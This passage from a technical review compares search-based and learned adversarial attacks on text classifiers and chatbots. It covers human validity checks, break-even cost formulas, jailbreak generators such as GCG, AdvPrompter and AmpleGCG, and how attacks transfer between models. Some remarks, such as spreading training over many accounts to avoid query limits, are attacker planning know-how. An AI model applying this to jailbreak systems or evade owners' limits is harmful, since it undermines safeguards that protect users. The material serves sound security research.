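| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that people gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original, but people also did this with 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. The results varied widely between attacks. For four of them, including TextFooler, the difference from unaltered texts could be due to chance. For BAE and CLARE, people did little better than guessing.

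The three attacks that take their substitutes from a language model (BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE) all did worse than those that use a word embedding, such as TextFooler. This is consistent with the difficulty language models have in telling synonyms from antonyms. The problem can reverse a ranking of attacks. In *OpenAttack*, BAE succeeded 77% of the time and PWWS, a greedy search over synonyms, succeeded 78% of the time, but PWWS's texts were much more likely to keep their label.

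An altered text can keep its label and still lose much of its meaning. People labeled TextFooler's texts correctly about as often as unaltered ones, but rated their preservation of the original meaning at 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). Half of TextFooler's texts also had more grammatical errors than the originals, according to a grammar checker.

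Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, and people found more heavily altered texts more suspicious. Real attacks may produce lightly altered texts more often, so the suspicion figures may be too high. FGA and IGA change at most 20% of the words, which may help explain why FGA raised the least suspicion. The number of changed words had no clear effect on whether people gave the original label.

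### Do paraphrases hold up better?

Human checks give a similar range of results for paraphrases and word swaps. In the tests described earlier, raters judged that SCPN's film reviews kept their label 77.1% of the time in one study and 51.5% in another, and the figure was 72% for Kassem and Saad's tuned paraphraser. These studies used different raters and instructions, so a difference of ten or twenty points between them may not mean much.

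In a check of 41 financial sentences, Roth and colleagues had the same people judge texts from both families. Texts from the most successful search, which could add and delete words, kept the original label about 50% of the time, compared with 59% for the tuned paraphraser. With so few sentences, the nine-point gap could easily be chance. Roth and colleagues had called the paraphraser's examples "human-preferred" in their 2022 workshop paper, but this later check is too small to support that claim.

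After a rough correction for invalid texts, the two attacks succeed about equally often. For the human check, Roth and colleagues generated paraphrases with a more varied method than the one behind their best results. With that method, the attack succeeded on about 80% of financial sentences. If 59% of those successes are valid, the corrected rate is about 47%. The search succeeded on 91.2%, and if half of those successes are valid, its corrected rate is about 46%. The estimate assumes that the 41 sentences were typical, but the researchers chose them partly by which attacks had succeeded.

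The correction may also penalize the paraphraser too heavily. The search returns one altered text per sentence, so the attack fails if that text is invalid. In its best setting, the paraphraser found an average of 27.6 successful texts per financial sentence. An attacker willing to read them could often pick one that keeps the meaning, though many are near-copies of each other and likely share the same flaw.

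### How much do the rules matter?

The constraint set can matter far more than the method of search. Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler, using human ratings to decide how similar the words and sentences had to be. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts, and added a grammar checker. People now agreed on average that the altered film reviews kept their meaning, and the attack almost stopped working:

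| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (textual entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (textual entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

They then replaced TextFooler's greedy search with the genetic algorithm and kept the constraints the same. On MR, this raised success from 91.1% to 95.0% under the original constraints and from 10.6% to 12.0% under the strict ones. (The 91.1% comes from a separate comparison, so it differs slightly from the table.) Changing the search therefore changed success by at most four points, compared with about 80 for changing the constraints. TextFooler had originally looked better than the genetic attack because its constraints were looser.

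The query budget can also reverse a ranking. On MR, the genetic algorithm did slightly better than the greedy search but used 3,226 queries per review, compared with 77. In *OpenAttack*, where the limit was 500, the genetic attack succeeded on 36% of sentences and TextFooler on 90%. The two attacks also used different constraints there, but a search that normally takes thousands of queries is at a severe disadvantage when limited to 500. Such a limit hinders an attack that relies on a trained generator much less, so tests with small budgets favour that kind of attack.

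Equal constraints are harder to define for a search and a paraphraser. When Morris and colleagues dropped one strict check at a time, dropping the check on the similarity of swapped words raised success on MR the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%. Dropping the sentence check raised it only to 28.7%, and dropping the grammar check to 11.6%. But the word check can't be applied to a paraphrase that reorders a sentence, or to a trigger, because neither has swapped words to compare. A search under the same rules as a paraphraser would have to pass only the sentence and grammar checks, so its fair score for comparison is closer to 52.9% than to 10.6%.

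The sentence check isn't neutral either. A text with one changed word can easily score 0.98, but a good paraphrase that changes the word order and half the vocabulary probably can't. Roth and colleagues required only 0.8, using a different similarity model, which lets more paraphrases pass but also more changes of meaning. The choice of threshold could therefore decide which family succeeds more often. Human judgement of the finished texts is a better common standard, but the experiment that applied it to both families used 41 sentences, too few to show which did better.

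The victim models in these comparisons are also all small and old, ranging from convolutional networks to BERT and its relatives, so the ranking could change against current language models. When Sultana and colleagues tested generic rewording on GPT-4o, it almost never worked, so feedback from the victim may be much more necessary for a paraphraser attacking a modern model than it was for SCPN attacking BERT.

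## When is a learned attack cheaper?

Le and colleagues claimed that learned attacks make mass attacks much more efficient, but gave no timings. A learned attack takes a lot of computing time to train but little to run on each input, so whether it saves time overall depends on how many inputs the attacker has. Published figures for attacks on film-review classifiers put the break-even point between about 5,000 and nearly a million reviews. For attacks on chatbots, it can be as low as a few dozen prompts, because each search takes far longer.

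### The break-even point

Let $s$ be the cost of a search on one input, $T$ the cost of training, and $g$ the cost of attacking one input with the trained generator. The unit can be queries or seconds, as long as it is the same for all three. For $N$ inputs, the two attacks cost:

$$C_{\text{search}} = Ns \qquad\qquad C_{\text{learned}} = T + Ng$$

Setting them equal gives the break-even number:

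$$N^{*} = \frac{T}{s - g}$$

If $g$ is at least as large as $s$, the learned attack never catches up.

This formula ignores success rates. Suppose the search succeeds on a share $p_s$ of inputs and the generator on a share $p_g$. An attacker who has plenty of inputs, and doesn't care which of them work, should compare the cost per success, $s/p_s$ against $(T/N + g)/p_g$. These are equal at:

$$N^{*} = \frac{T}{s\,\dfrac{p_g}{p_s} - g}$$

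In an invented example, a generator takes 10,000 queries to train and then 10 queries per input, while a search takes 60 queries per input. If their success rates are equal, the generator matches the search in queries per successful attack after 200 inputs. If the generator succeeds half as often, it takes 500 inputs. These calculations don't help an attacker who needs one particular text to work, because that attacker mostly wants the highest success rate.

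### How many queries does training take?

Roth and colleagues don't report how many queries their tuned paraphraser used in training, but their settings allow a rough upper estimate. For film reviews, they trained on 2,972 reviews for at most 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and used another 367 reviews to decide when to stop. In each epoch, the network writes one paraphrase of every training review to learn from. It also writes 48 of every training review to update the reward baseline, and 48 of every validation review. If each paraphrase costs one query, an epoch takes:

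$$2{,}972 + 48 \times 2{,}972 + 48 \times 367 = 163{,}244$$

One hundred epochs take about 16.3 million queries. The table uses this figure for $T$ and 48 queries for $g$. It has two columns of break-even points because the paper gives two success rates for the paraphraser on film reviews, 85.5% and 61.9%.

| Search attack | Queries per review | Success | Break-even if the paraphraser succeeds 85.5% of the time | If 61.9% |
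|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 52 | 67.7% | 920,000 reviews | never |
| Embedding substitutes, beam of 5 | 327 | 79.4% | 54,000 | 79,000 |
| Embedding substitutes, genetic | 512 | 86.9% | 36,000 | 52,000 |
| Added, deleted and replaced words, beam of 5 | 976 | 93.9% | 19,000 | 27,000 |

These numbers could be far too high, since training may have stopped well before the hundredth epoch. With ten epochs, every break-even point would be a tenth as large. The attacker also doesn't need to query the victim with a paraphrase that fails a constraint, because it earns no reward whatever the victim's answer. But the 85.5% comes from the best of three training runs, and an attacker who trains three times and keeps the best needs three times as many training queries.

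The comparison with TextFooler depends heavily on how the attacker uses the 48 paraphrases. Roth and colleagues send all of them, but an attacker could stop at the first success. On average, 19.6 of the 48 work. If the successful attacks were spread evenly over the reviews that the paraphraser can break, the first success would come after about two tries. The 14.5% of reviews that it cannot break would use all 48, bringing the overall average to about nine queries. The real average must be higher, because some reviews have only a few working paraphrases. At nine queries per review, the break-even point against TextFooler falls from 920,000 to about 290,000.

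A universal trigger takes far fewer queries to fit. The original method tests 60 candidate phrases per batch for a three-word trigger, so one pass over 436 reviews takes about 26,000 queries to the victim model. The number of passes varies, but assuming ten, the total is about 262,000. TextFooler uses 52 queries per review, so with that total and equal success rates, the trigger breaks even after about 5,000 reviews.

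### Which queries can the defender see?

The owner of a victim model can count and limit the queries it receives, but can't see how long the attacker's own computer runs. It therefore matters whether training sends queries to the victim model or runs entirely on the attacker's computer.

If the attacker can reach the victim only through its public interface, all of the paraphraser's millions of training queries must go through that interface. A limit of a few thousand queries a day would make this training impractical, but TextFooler could still attack dozens of reviews a day. In this setting, training can use more queries than any realistic campaign would save.

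If the attacker has a copy of the victim, or a surrogate, none of the training queries reach the owner. But the same copy also lets a search attacker run the whole search at home and send only the finished text. Both attacks then need as little as one visible query per input, and the remaining difference is computing time. (With a surrogate, both also depend on transfer.)

A learned attack has a clear advantage in visible queries only when the attacker could train on the victim earlier but now gets just a few tries per input. This could happen if the victim's owner introduces a limit after the training, or if the attacker spreads the training over many accounts and months.

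### A generator that needs no source text

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, report both training time and time per text. They argue that ordinary attacks need real texts with known labels, which limits how many adversarial examples an attacker can make. Their generator can write a new review without starting from an existing one. The new review counts as an adversarial example if, for instance, a reader would consider it negative but the victim classifier labels it positive.

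The generator is a variational autoencoder for text. Its encoder turns a review into a short list of numbers, and its decoder generates a review from such a list and a chosen label. Training keeps the lists close to a standard bell curve, so the attacker can later generate reviews without the encoder by giving the decoder random numbers drawn from that curve and a label.

Training first teaches the autoencoder to reproduce real reviews, then adds two further losses:

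$$L = L_{\text{autoencoder}} + \phi\, L_{\text{attack}} + \sum_{k} L_{\text{discriminator},\,k}$$

The attack loss falls as the victim assigns more probability to the wrong label, and the weight $\phi$ sets how much this loss counts. The Gumbel-softmax trick, which MALCOM also uses, lets the gradient of this loss pass through the choice of words. Each label $k$ has its own discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated reviews from real ones with that label. Training therefore pushes the generator to write reviews that resemble real negative reviews closely enough to fool their discriminator, but that the victim classifies as positive.

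Ren and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network on short film reviews and on IMDB. They checked 100 texts by hand in each setting. A text was valid if a person gave it the chosen label and the classifier didn't.

| Version | Short reviews: classifier fooled | Valid | IMDB: classifier fooled | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With discriminators | 90.2% | 75% | 93.9% | 73% |
| Without discriminators | 94.1% | 15% | 94.3% | 12% |

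Without the attack loss, the classifier mislabelled only 10.3% of the short reviews and 20.1% of the IMDB ones. Without the discriminators, nearly all the apparent successes were invalid, because the easiest way to get a "positive" review classified as negative is to add a word such as "bad", which makes a reader judge it negative too.

The generator can also rewrite an existing review, so it can be compared with search attacks. It succeeded on 87.1% of short reviews and 92.8% of IMDB reviews, slightly ahead of TextBugger's 85.1% and 90.5%. Training took about one hour for the short reviews and three for IMDB. After training, the generator needed 0.014 seconds per text, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger and 0.7 for an attack that moves word vectors along the gradient and picks the nearest words.

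Ren and colleagues call their method much faster, which is true only after training. If the times per text hold for both datasets, the break-even points are:

| Rival attack | Short reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 100,000 texts | 300,000 texts |
| Gradient attack | 5,200 texts | 15,700 texts |

The collection of short reviews contains 10,662 texts and IMDB contains 50,000. An attacker could rewrite every review in either collection and still not recover the training time compared with TextBugger. The generator pays off against TextBugger only if the attacker wants more texts than there are labelled reviews to start from, which is the situation that Ren and colleagues had in mind. (The 10,662 reviews are also fewer than any of the break-even points for the tuned paraphraser in the earlier table, since Roth and colleagues used the same collection.)

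However, not every generated text is usable. In a sample of a million, a little over 70% were unique by a fairly lenient test based on shared four-word sequences. If three quarters of the texts are valid, 70% are unique, and validity and uniqueness are independent, each usable text takes about 0.027 seconds to generate. That is still about half of TextBugger's time, and some of TextBugger's texts are also invalid.

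### What pushes the cost back up?

Several tries per input raise $g$. In computing time, this hardly matters for a small generator, which can write dozens of texts in one batch. In queries, ten tries cost ten times as much as one. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) gives a simple formula for the benefit. If each try succeeds with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is:

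$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^k$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and independent tries, at least one of ten tries succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of thirty succeeds 96% of the time. As with SCPN's paraphrases, tries on the same input tend to fail together, so extra tries help less than they would if independent.

If the owner replaces the victim after every $M$ attacked inputs and the attacker has to retrain each time, the cost per input is $T/M + g$. The learned attack is then cheaper only if $M$ is larger than the break-even number, however long the campaign lasts. Roth and colleagues' training runs each took between about 4 and 64 hours on one graphics card. If the victim changed every week, a 64-hour run would leave a little over four days to use the generator. A search needs no retraining, so it can start on the new model with the next input.

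Training data can be expensive too. Some generators learn by imitating the output of a search, so someone has to run that search first. If it covers $M$ inputs, then $T$ is at least $Ms$, and the break-even number is at least:

$$\frac{Ms}{s-g} > M$$

At equal success rates, a generator trained on search results can save work only if the attacker has more inputs to attack than the search has already covered. The exception is an attacker who can get the results without running the search, for instance from a published collection.

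### Why generators pay off sooner against chatbots

Developers of language models often look for failures by attacking their own systems before others do, a practice called red-teaming. A common test is the jailbreak, an input that gets a chatbot to comply with a request it should refuse. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another, and in some versions they first trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG, a search attack that uses gradients, much as HotFlip does, to choose text that makes compliance more likely when added to a request. GCG can search separately for each request or fit one phrase to many, like a universal trigger.

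Searching for an attack on a chatbot takes far more computation than searching for one on a film-review classifier. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports that even a faster variant of GCG needs 32,000 evaluations of a surrogate model for each successful prompt, about 600 times the number of queries TextFooler makes per film review. The models are also much larger, so each evaluation takes more computation. With such a large $s$, a generator can quickly make up for the computation spent on even a long training run.

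In *AdvPrompter*, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) make this argument explicitly in terms of amortised optimisation. They trained a language model to write a natural-sounding addition suited to each request and meant to make the victim model comply. Training took about 16 hours on two graphics cards for victims with 7 billion parameters, and 20 hours for those with 13 billion. The table shows success on Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot from 2023, but the search times are averages over several victims.

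| Attack | Computing time | Success with one try | With ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search per request | 20.6 minutes per request | 99.1% | not reported |
| GCG, one phrase for all requests | 5.6 hours per phrase | 36.7% | 82.7%, with ten phrases |
| AdvPrompter | about 16 hours once, then 1–2 seconds per request | 33.4% | 87.5% |

The paper's main claim, that AdvPrompter is about 800 times faster than earlier attacks, leaves out training. Accounting for training and success rates, AdvPrompter breaks even with the separate searches after about 54 requests if the attacker makes ten tries, or 140 if the attacker makes one. If the searches ran on a single graphics card, comparing equal amounts of hardware doubles these numbers. Either way, they are hundreds or thousands of times smaller than most break-even points for film reviews.

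An attacker who makes only one try per request does better with a single phrase than with AdvPrompter. The phrase succeeds slightly more often, and it takes less total time than searching anew for each request after about 44 requests, compared with 140 for AdvPrompter. For ten tries, the attacker has to fit ten phrases, which takes about 56 hours and saves time only after about 195 requests. AdvPrompter can write ten additions without further training, so it then takes less time and succeeds more often. Under a stricter grader, which judges whether the answer is really harmful instead of looking for words of refusal, the ten-try scores fell to 72.8% for AdvPrompter and 69.0% for the phrases. AdvPrompter also writes natural text, which filters are less likely to catch.

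In AdvPrompter's results, repeated tries also succeed less often than the formula predicts. One try succeeded on 33.4% of requests and ten tries on 87.5%, but the formula, which assumes that tries are independent, gives 98.3% for ten. On the larger Vicuna-13B, one try succeeded on 19.5% of requests and ten tries on 67.5%, while the formula gives 88.6%.

Savings in computing time don't help if the generator fails to learn. Against Llama-2, which had more safety training, AdvPrompter succeeded on 7.7% of new requests in ten tries, while separate GCG searches succeeded on 23.7% in one try. When Paulus and colleagues first trained the generator on examples made against Vicuna-13B, its ten-try success on Llama-2 rose to 46.1%. An attacker may therefore not have to repeat the full training for a new target model, although Paulus and colleagues don't report how much time this saves.

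### What a six-minute attack leaves out

Liao and Sun (2024) report an even larger difference in speed in *AmpleGCG*. Running a separate GCG search for each of 100 requests against Llama-2 took 122 hours. Their trained generator took a total of six minutes to write 200 additions for each of the same requests, and at least one addition worked for 99% of them. With 50 additions per request, it took 50 seconds and succeeded on 83%.

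The six minutes depend on a great deal of earlier searching. Liao and Sun trained the generator on successful texts from GCG, which they had run on 445 requests. At 122 hours per 100 requests, this would take about 540 hours for Llama-2 alone, before any training. The benchmark contains only 520 requests, so at equal success rates, the generator could save time on at most the remaining 75. To save time overall, it would have to be used on enough new requests to make up for the initial searching and training.

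The comparison of success rates also favored the generator over the search attack, GCG. Liao and Sun drew 56 of the 100 test requests from those on which GCG had already failed, even when they tried every text it had produced during its searches. Impressively, the generator, trained only on the searches' successes, succeeded on all 56 when it wrote 1,000 additions for each. But the test doesn't show how much better than GCG the generator would do on a random selection of requests.

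Shared phrases take less computing here, even for many tries, because Liao and Sun saved 257 of them from a single six-hour fitting. The phrase with the lowest loss worked on 39% of the requests, but for 94% of the requests, at least one of the 257 worked. The generator's success rate with 200 tries was five percentage points higher, but it took roughly ninety times as much computing once the 540 hours are included.

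Both results depend on hundreds of tries per request, which a company could notice and block. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a successor that addresses this weakness by aiming for more successes in fewer attempts.

### Have generators replaced search?

Recent work increasingly combines learned generators with search. AmpleGCG trains its generator on the results of finished searches. AdvPrompter runs a search inside its training loop. The generator proposes words, the search keeps the ones that work best on the victim, and the generator then learns from the result. As the generator improves, the search improves too, because it starts from better proposals. Paulus and colleagues also tried training AdvPrompter's generator by reinforcement learning alone, but that version performed too poorly to include in the main comparison.

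A generator can also provide the starting point for a search. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) does this for attacks on models that read both images and text, though the attack changes the image. With a good starting point, 100 steps of search did about as well as 300 steps from a random one. The saving per image is then the difference between the long and the short search, less the cost of the generator:

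$$N^{*} = \frac{T}{C_{300} - C_{100} - g} = \frac{13.1 \times 10^{18}}{(893.3 - 297.8 - 0.37) \times 10^{12}} \approx 22{,}000$$

The paper also describes a simpler search that takes 57 trillion arithmetic operations per image instead of 893 trillion. If the starting point also saved two thirds of that search, the break-even number would rise to about 350,000 images. The same generator is therefore less likely to reduce total computation for an attacker whose search already takes few operations.

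Other methods avoid training a generator for each victim. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* uses an off-the-shelf language model that can fill in any missing part of a text, so it can propose requests likely to lead to a given answer. The attacker does no training, so the method saves work from the first request if sampling takes less work than a search. It succeeded on every request against three ordinary chatbots, where GCG succeeded on between 70% and 97%. On three versions of Llama 3 trained to resist attacks, it succeeded on between 88% and 100% of requests, and GCG on between 1% and 20%. But the attacker still has to try several samples on the victim and keep one that works. By the three questions used for paraphrasers, this is a search with very good candidates, because the model learned nothing about the victim.

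*RECAP* (2026) reuses earlier work more directly. It stores the results of past searches and, for a new request, looks up ones that worked on similar requests. This avoids training a generator, but somebody still has to run the original searches.

Such methods are attractive because sampling an answer takes little computing. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) compares the computing needed for one step of several search attacks with that needed to sample one more answer from an 8-billion-parameter victim model. One GCG step takes as much computing as sampling about 87 answers, and the figure for the other attacks ranges from about 25 to 420. An attacker with a private copy of the model can therefore often gain more from sampling extra answers than from running extra search steps. If the model is behind a public interface, however, each extra answer requires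 a query that the owner can count.

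## Do learned attacks transfer better to other models?

Learned attacks as a group do not transfer better than search attacks. When Le, Wang and Lee tried both kinds on fake-news detectors that the attackers had not used, MALCOM, a learned attack, did best, but the universal trigger, also learned, did worse than HotFlip, a search attack. Other experiments suggest that transfer depends more on how similar the surrogate is to the target model, and on how many surrogates the attacker uses, than on whether the attack learns or searches.

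### Why text made against one model can fool another

Models trained on the same data learn the same accidental patterns. For example, nearly any model trained on SNLI will link "nobody" to contradiction, so an attack that exploits this link should work on all models that learned it.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, list further explanations from research on images. Different models tend to rely on similar fragile features, and transfer also depends on how complex the models are and how similar their gradients are. The role of gradients follows from the kind of estimate that HotFlip uses. Let $g_s$ be the surrogate's gradient and $g_v$ the victim's, with an angle $\varphi$ between them. If the attacker moves the input a short distance $\epsilon$ along $g_s$, the victim's loss changes by about:

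$$\epsilon\, \lVert g_v \rVert \cos\varphi$$

When the gradients point the same way, the attack works as well as one made against the victim itself. When they are at right angles, it achieves nothing. (Swapping a word is a large change, so for text this is only a rough guide.)

A simple model shows what fitting on many inputs can and can't do for transfer. Suppose that adding phrase $t$ to text $x$ raises the loss of surrogate $s$ by:

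$$\Delta_s(x,t) = c(t) + u_s(t) + e_s(x,t)$$

Here $c$ is the effect that all models share, $u_s$ is a quirk of this surrogate that shows up on every text, and $e_s$ is a quirk that shows up only on this text. A learned attack averages over many texts, so the $e_s$ terms cancel out. A search on a single text does no averaging, so it may pick an edit that works only because $e_s$ is large. This is why we might expect learned attacks to transfer better.

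But averaging over texts does not change $u_s$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that phrase A has a shared effect of 2 and a quirk of 3, while phrase B has a shared effect of 4 and no quirk. The attacker picks A, which scores 5 on the surrogate, however many texts they use. On a model without that quirk, A scores only 2, while B would have scored 4. A second surrogate would help. If A's quirk there is −1, its average over both surrogates is 3, below B's 4, so the attacker picks B.

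The model also omits an advantage of search. Unlike a fixed phrase, a search can exploit weaknesses that are specific to one text but common to all models. For example, a review's verdict may depend on a single word.

The hope that universal attacks transfer to other models came partly from research on images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found a single faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most images when added to them, and reported in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that such patterns also transfer well to other networks.

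### Comments tried on five unseen detectors

In the black-box test in *MALCOM*, every attack used one recurrent network as its surrogate. Le, Wang and Lee then added the resulting comments to articles classified by five other detectors, one of which was another recurrent network of the same design. Every attack aimed to get the article labeled "real". The table gives success rates, and its averages cover the five unseen detectors.

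| Attack | GossipCop: surrogate | Unseen: average | Unseen: range | PHEME: surrogate | Unseen: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCat alone | 49.7% | 72.5% | 67.0–80.2% | 78.4% | 74.6% |
| TextBugger | 74.9% | 76.7% | 73.6–83.2% | 97.5% | 81.7% |
| HotFlip | 80.3% | 82.0% | 76.5–86.6% | 95.8% | 81.9% |
| Universal trigger | 92.9% | 77.0% | 72.2–81.7% | 95.1% | 77.2% |
| MALCOM | 98.1% | 92.1% | 87.6–96.3% | 96.6% | 86.5% |

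On GossipCop, a copied comment with no changes (the baseline in the first row) fooled the unseen detectors far more often than it fooled the surrogate, so the unseen detectors were easier to push towards "real". That is why HotFlip and TextBugger seem to do slightly better on models they never attacked.

The three attacks in the middle rows all start from the copied comment, so they should be judged by how much they add to its success rate. On GossipCop, the trigger added 43 percentage points on the surrogate but only 4.5 on the unseen detectors, while HotFlip added 31 points on the surrogate and 9.6 on the unseen detectors. Against one of the five detectors, the trigger lowered the copied comment's success rate from 77.4% to 74.5%. HotFlip beat the trigger on all five detectors on GossipCop and on four of the five on PHEME.

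The limit of 30 topic words handicapped the trigger, and a free choice of words might have produced one that transfers better. But the trigger still succeeded on the surrogate, which suggests that it relies on features specific to the surrogate.

MALCOM clearly transferred best, though it led HotFlip by less than five points on PHEME. It was also the least constrained attack, as in the white-box test. Without its style module, MALCOM did as well on the unseen GossipCop detectors and better on PHEME, where it averaged 92.6%. If that version had collapsed into repeating a few words, its comments were much like a long universal trigger. That would mean a fixed phrase can transfer well when it is long and unconstrained enough, and the poor result of the universal trigger actually tested would be only weak evidence against fixed phrases in general.

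The surrogate and the five other detectors all trained on the same articles and comments, which favoured every attack in the table. Le, Wang and Lee justify this by arguing that different detectors will share much of their training data, because reliably labelled fake news is scarce and fact-checkers publish it. But they expect a large overlap in practice, not identical data, and the experiment doesn't measure how quickly transfer weakens as the overlap shrinks.

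The table supports what Le and colleagues claimed about transfer in 2020 for MALCOM, but not for the trigger. The *MALCOM* paper, which shares two authors with the 2020 paper, reports that the trigger transferred worst of the attacks tested. Le and colleagues' support for their claim about the trigger therefore has to come from Wallace and colleagues.

### How well did the first triggers transfer?

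The strongest evidence of transfer in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* comes from textual entailment. Wallace and colleagues fitted single words on two models jointly and tested them on a third, which shared its architecture with one of the two but used different word embeddings. On entailment pairs, the five best words lowered the third model's accuracy by an average of 90 percentage points, slightly more than on the two fitting models. On neutral pairs, its accuracy fell by 64 points, compared with 81 and 64 points on the other two.

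The attacks do transfer on SNLI, but random phrases did almost as well there as fitted ones, so SNLI itself accounts for most of the transfer.

Transfer was inconsistent in reading comprehension, where such patterns explain less. The surrogate was BiDAF, a recurrent question-answering model. The attackers tested the triggers on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two variants of BiDAF, one using ELMo embeddings (which depend on the surrounding sentence) and one that reads characters. In each cell, the first figure is for a trigger fitted on one BiDAF model, and the second is for a trigger fitted on two BiDAF models with different random starting points.

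| Question | Surrogate | QANet | ELMo version | Character version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6%, 31.6% | 14.2%, 14.2% | 49.7%, 49.7% | 20.6%, 20.6% |
| Who | 48.3%, 34.4% | 21.9%, 28.9% | 4.2%, 7.3% | 15.4%, 33.5% |
| When | 44.0%, 39.4% | 20.8%, 25.1% | 31.4%, 24.8% | 18.0%, 18.4% |
| Where | 46.7%, 42.9% | 9.4%, 14.4% | 5.9%, 30.7% | 9.4%, 8.4% |

Most triggers lost more than half their success on a new model, although the "why" trigger did better on the ELMo version than on the surrogate. Some of the remaining success may come from the false answer itself, which worked fairly often on the surrogate without any words around it, especially for "when" questions.

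The second figures largely match the simple model's predictions. Using two surrogates made the triggers weaker on BiDAF and usually stronger on the other models. Wallace and colleagues say that this improved transfer for every question type except "why", where the search found the same trigger again. That slightly overstates the improvement, because the average for "when" questions barely changed.

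The triggers had also overfitted to BiDAF. Deleting words from a trigger always weakened it on BiDAF but could strengthen it on the ELMo version, where shortening a "why" trigger raised its success rate from 49.7% to 72.9%. However, the attackers chose which words to delete by querying the ELMo version, so the higher figure reflects a small search against that model as well as transfer.

For text generation, the trigger fitted on the smallest GPT-2 worked almost as well on the next larger one, which produced explicitly racist text 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the smaller. These are two sizes of the same model, so the surrogate and victim were about as similar as they can be. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they attacked models trained on the same dataset, and they leave triggers that work across datasets to future research.

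### What makes two classifiers similar enough?

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured transfer between 63 classifiers of news topics and film reviews. They ran two search attacks, PWWS and the genetic attack, against each model, then tested 500 successful adversarial texts on the others.

Some victim models are easier to fool than others, so the researchers measured a base rate for each design by training two copies from different random starting points and transferring attacks from one to the other. They then changed one feature of the surrogate at a time. The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate fell below the base rate with each change.

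| What differs | News, PWWS | Film reviews, PWWS | News, genetic | Film reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the model splits text | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word embeddings | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The way a model splits text (tokenisation) mattered most in every column, probably because a model that reads whole words treats a rare synonym as an entirely different symbol, while one that reads characters or word pieces still recognises familiar fragments. With the genetic attack, the differences ranked in the same order but none reduced transfer by more than five points, so a mismatch hurts some attacks more than others.

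Transfer rates also depended on the direction of transfer. In PWWS attacks on news texts, those made against one kind of recurrent network fooled BERT-type models 19.0% of the time, compared with 35.7% in the reverse direction. Even between recurrent networks of the same kind, the rate was only 44.8%. An attacker who runs a search against a single surrogate should therefore expect most of the texts that fool it to fail on the victim.

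### Choosing several surrogates

Yuan and colleagues reduced this problem by attacking several surrogates at once, using the average of their scores. Trying every possible set of surrogates would take too long, so they used a genetic algorithm to choose the set. It starts with random sets of a fixed size, combines good ones, occasionally replaces a member, and keeps the sets that score best on this measure:

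$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T}\; \max_{s \in S,\, s \neq t}\; \min_{a}\; r(s,t,a)$$

Here $r(s,t,a)$ is the share of texts made against model $s$ with attack $a$ that also fool model $t$, and $T$ is the set of all models. For each victim $t$, the formula takes the surrogate that transfers best to it, judged by whichever of the two attacks transfers worse. A set therefore scores well if it contains at least one good surrogate for every victim. The algorithm chooses a set using only the transfer rates between pairs of models, so it never has to attack a whole set.

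These sets usually produced texts that transferred better than those from sets picked by an experienced researcher. Some beat the base rate, so texts made against several different models can transfer to a victim better than texts made against a second copy of the victim's own design. Beyond six surrogates, each additional one helped less.

Yuan and colleagues then used six surrogate models to build a learned attack. For every synonym swap and every label, they averaged the swap's effect on the six models over all the training texts where it could be made. This produced a table of rules, such as replacing "excellent" with "splendid" in a negative review. The attacker applies the strongest rules that fit a new text, changing up to 30% of its words, without querying the victim model.

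They compared these rules with rules based only on word counts in the training data, and with searches that could query the victim directly:

| Victims | Rules from six models | Rules from word counts | PWWS, with queries | Genetic, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: all 63 models | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| News: BERT | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| Film reviews: all 63 models | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
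| Film reviews: BERT | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

On news texts, the rules matched a search that queried the victim model about 176 times per text. This is stronger evidence for learned attacks than any of the universal trigger results. On SNLI, rules fitted in the same way succeeded on 68% to 74% of texts against three models from outside the pool, within two percentage points of TextFooler attacking those models directly.

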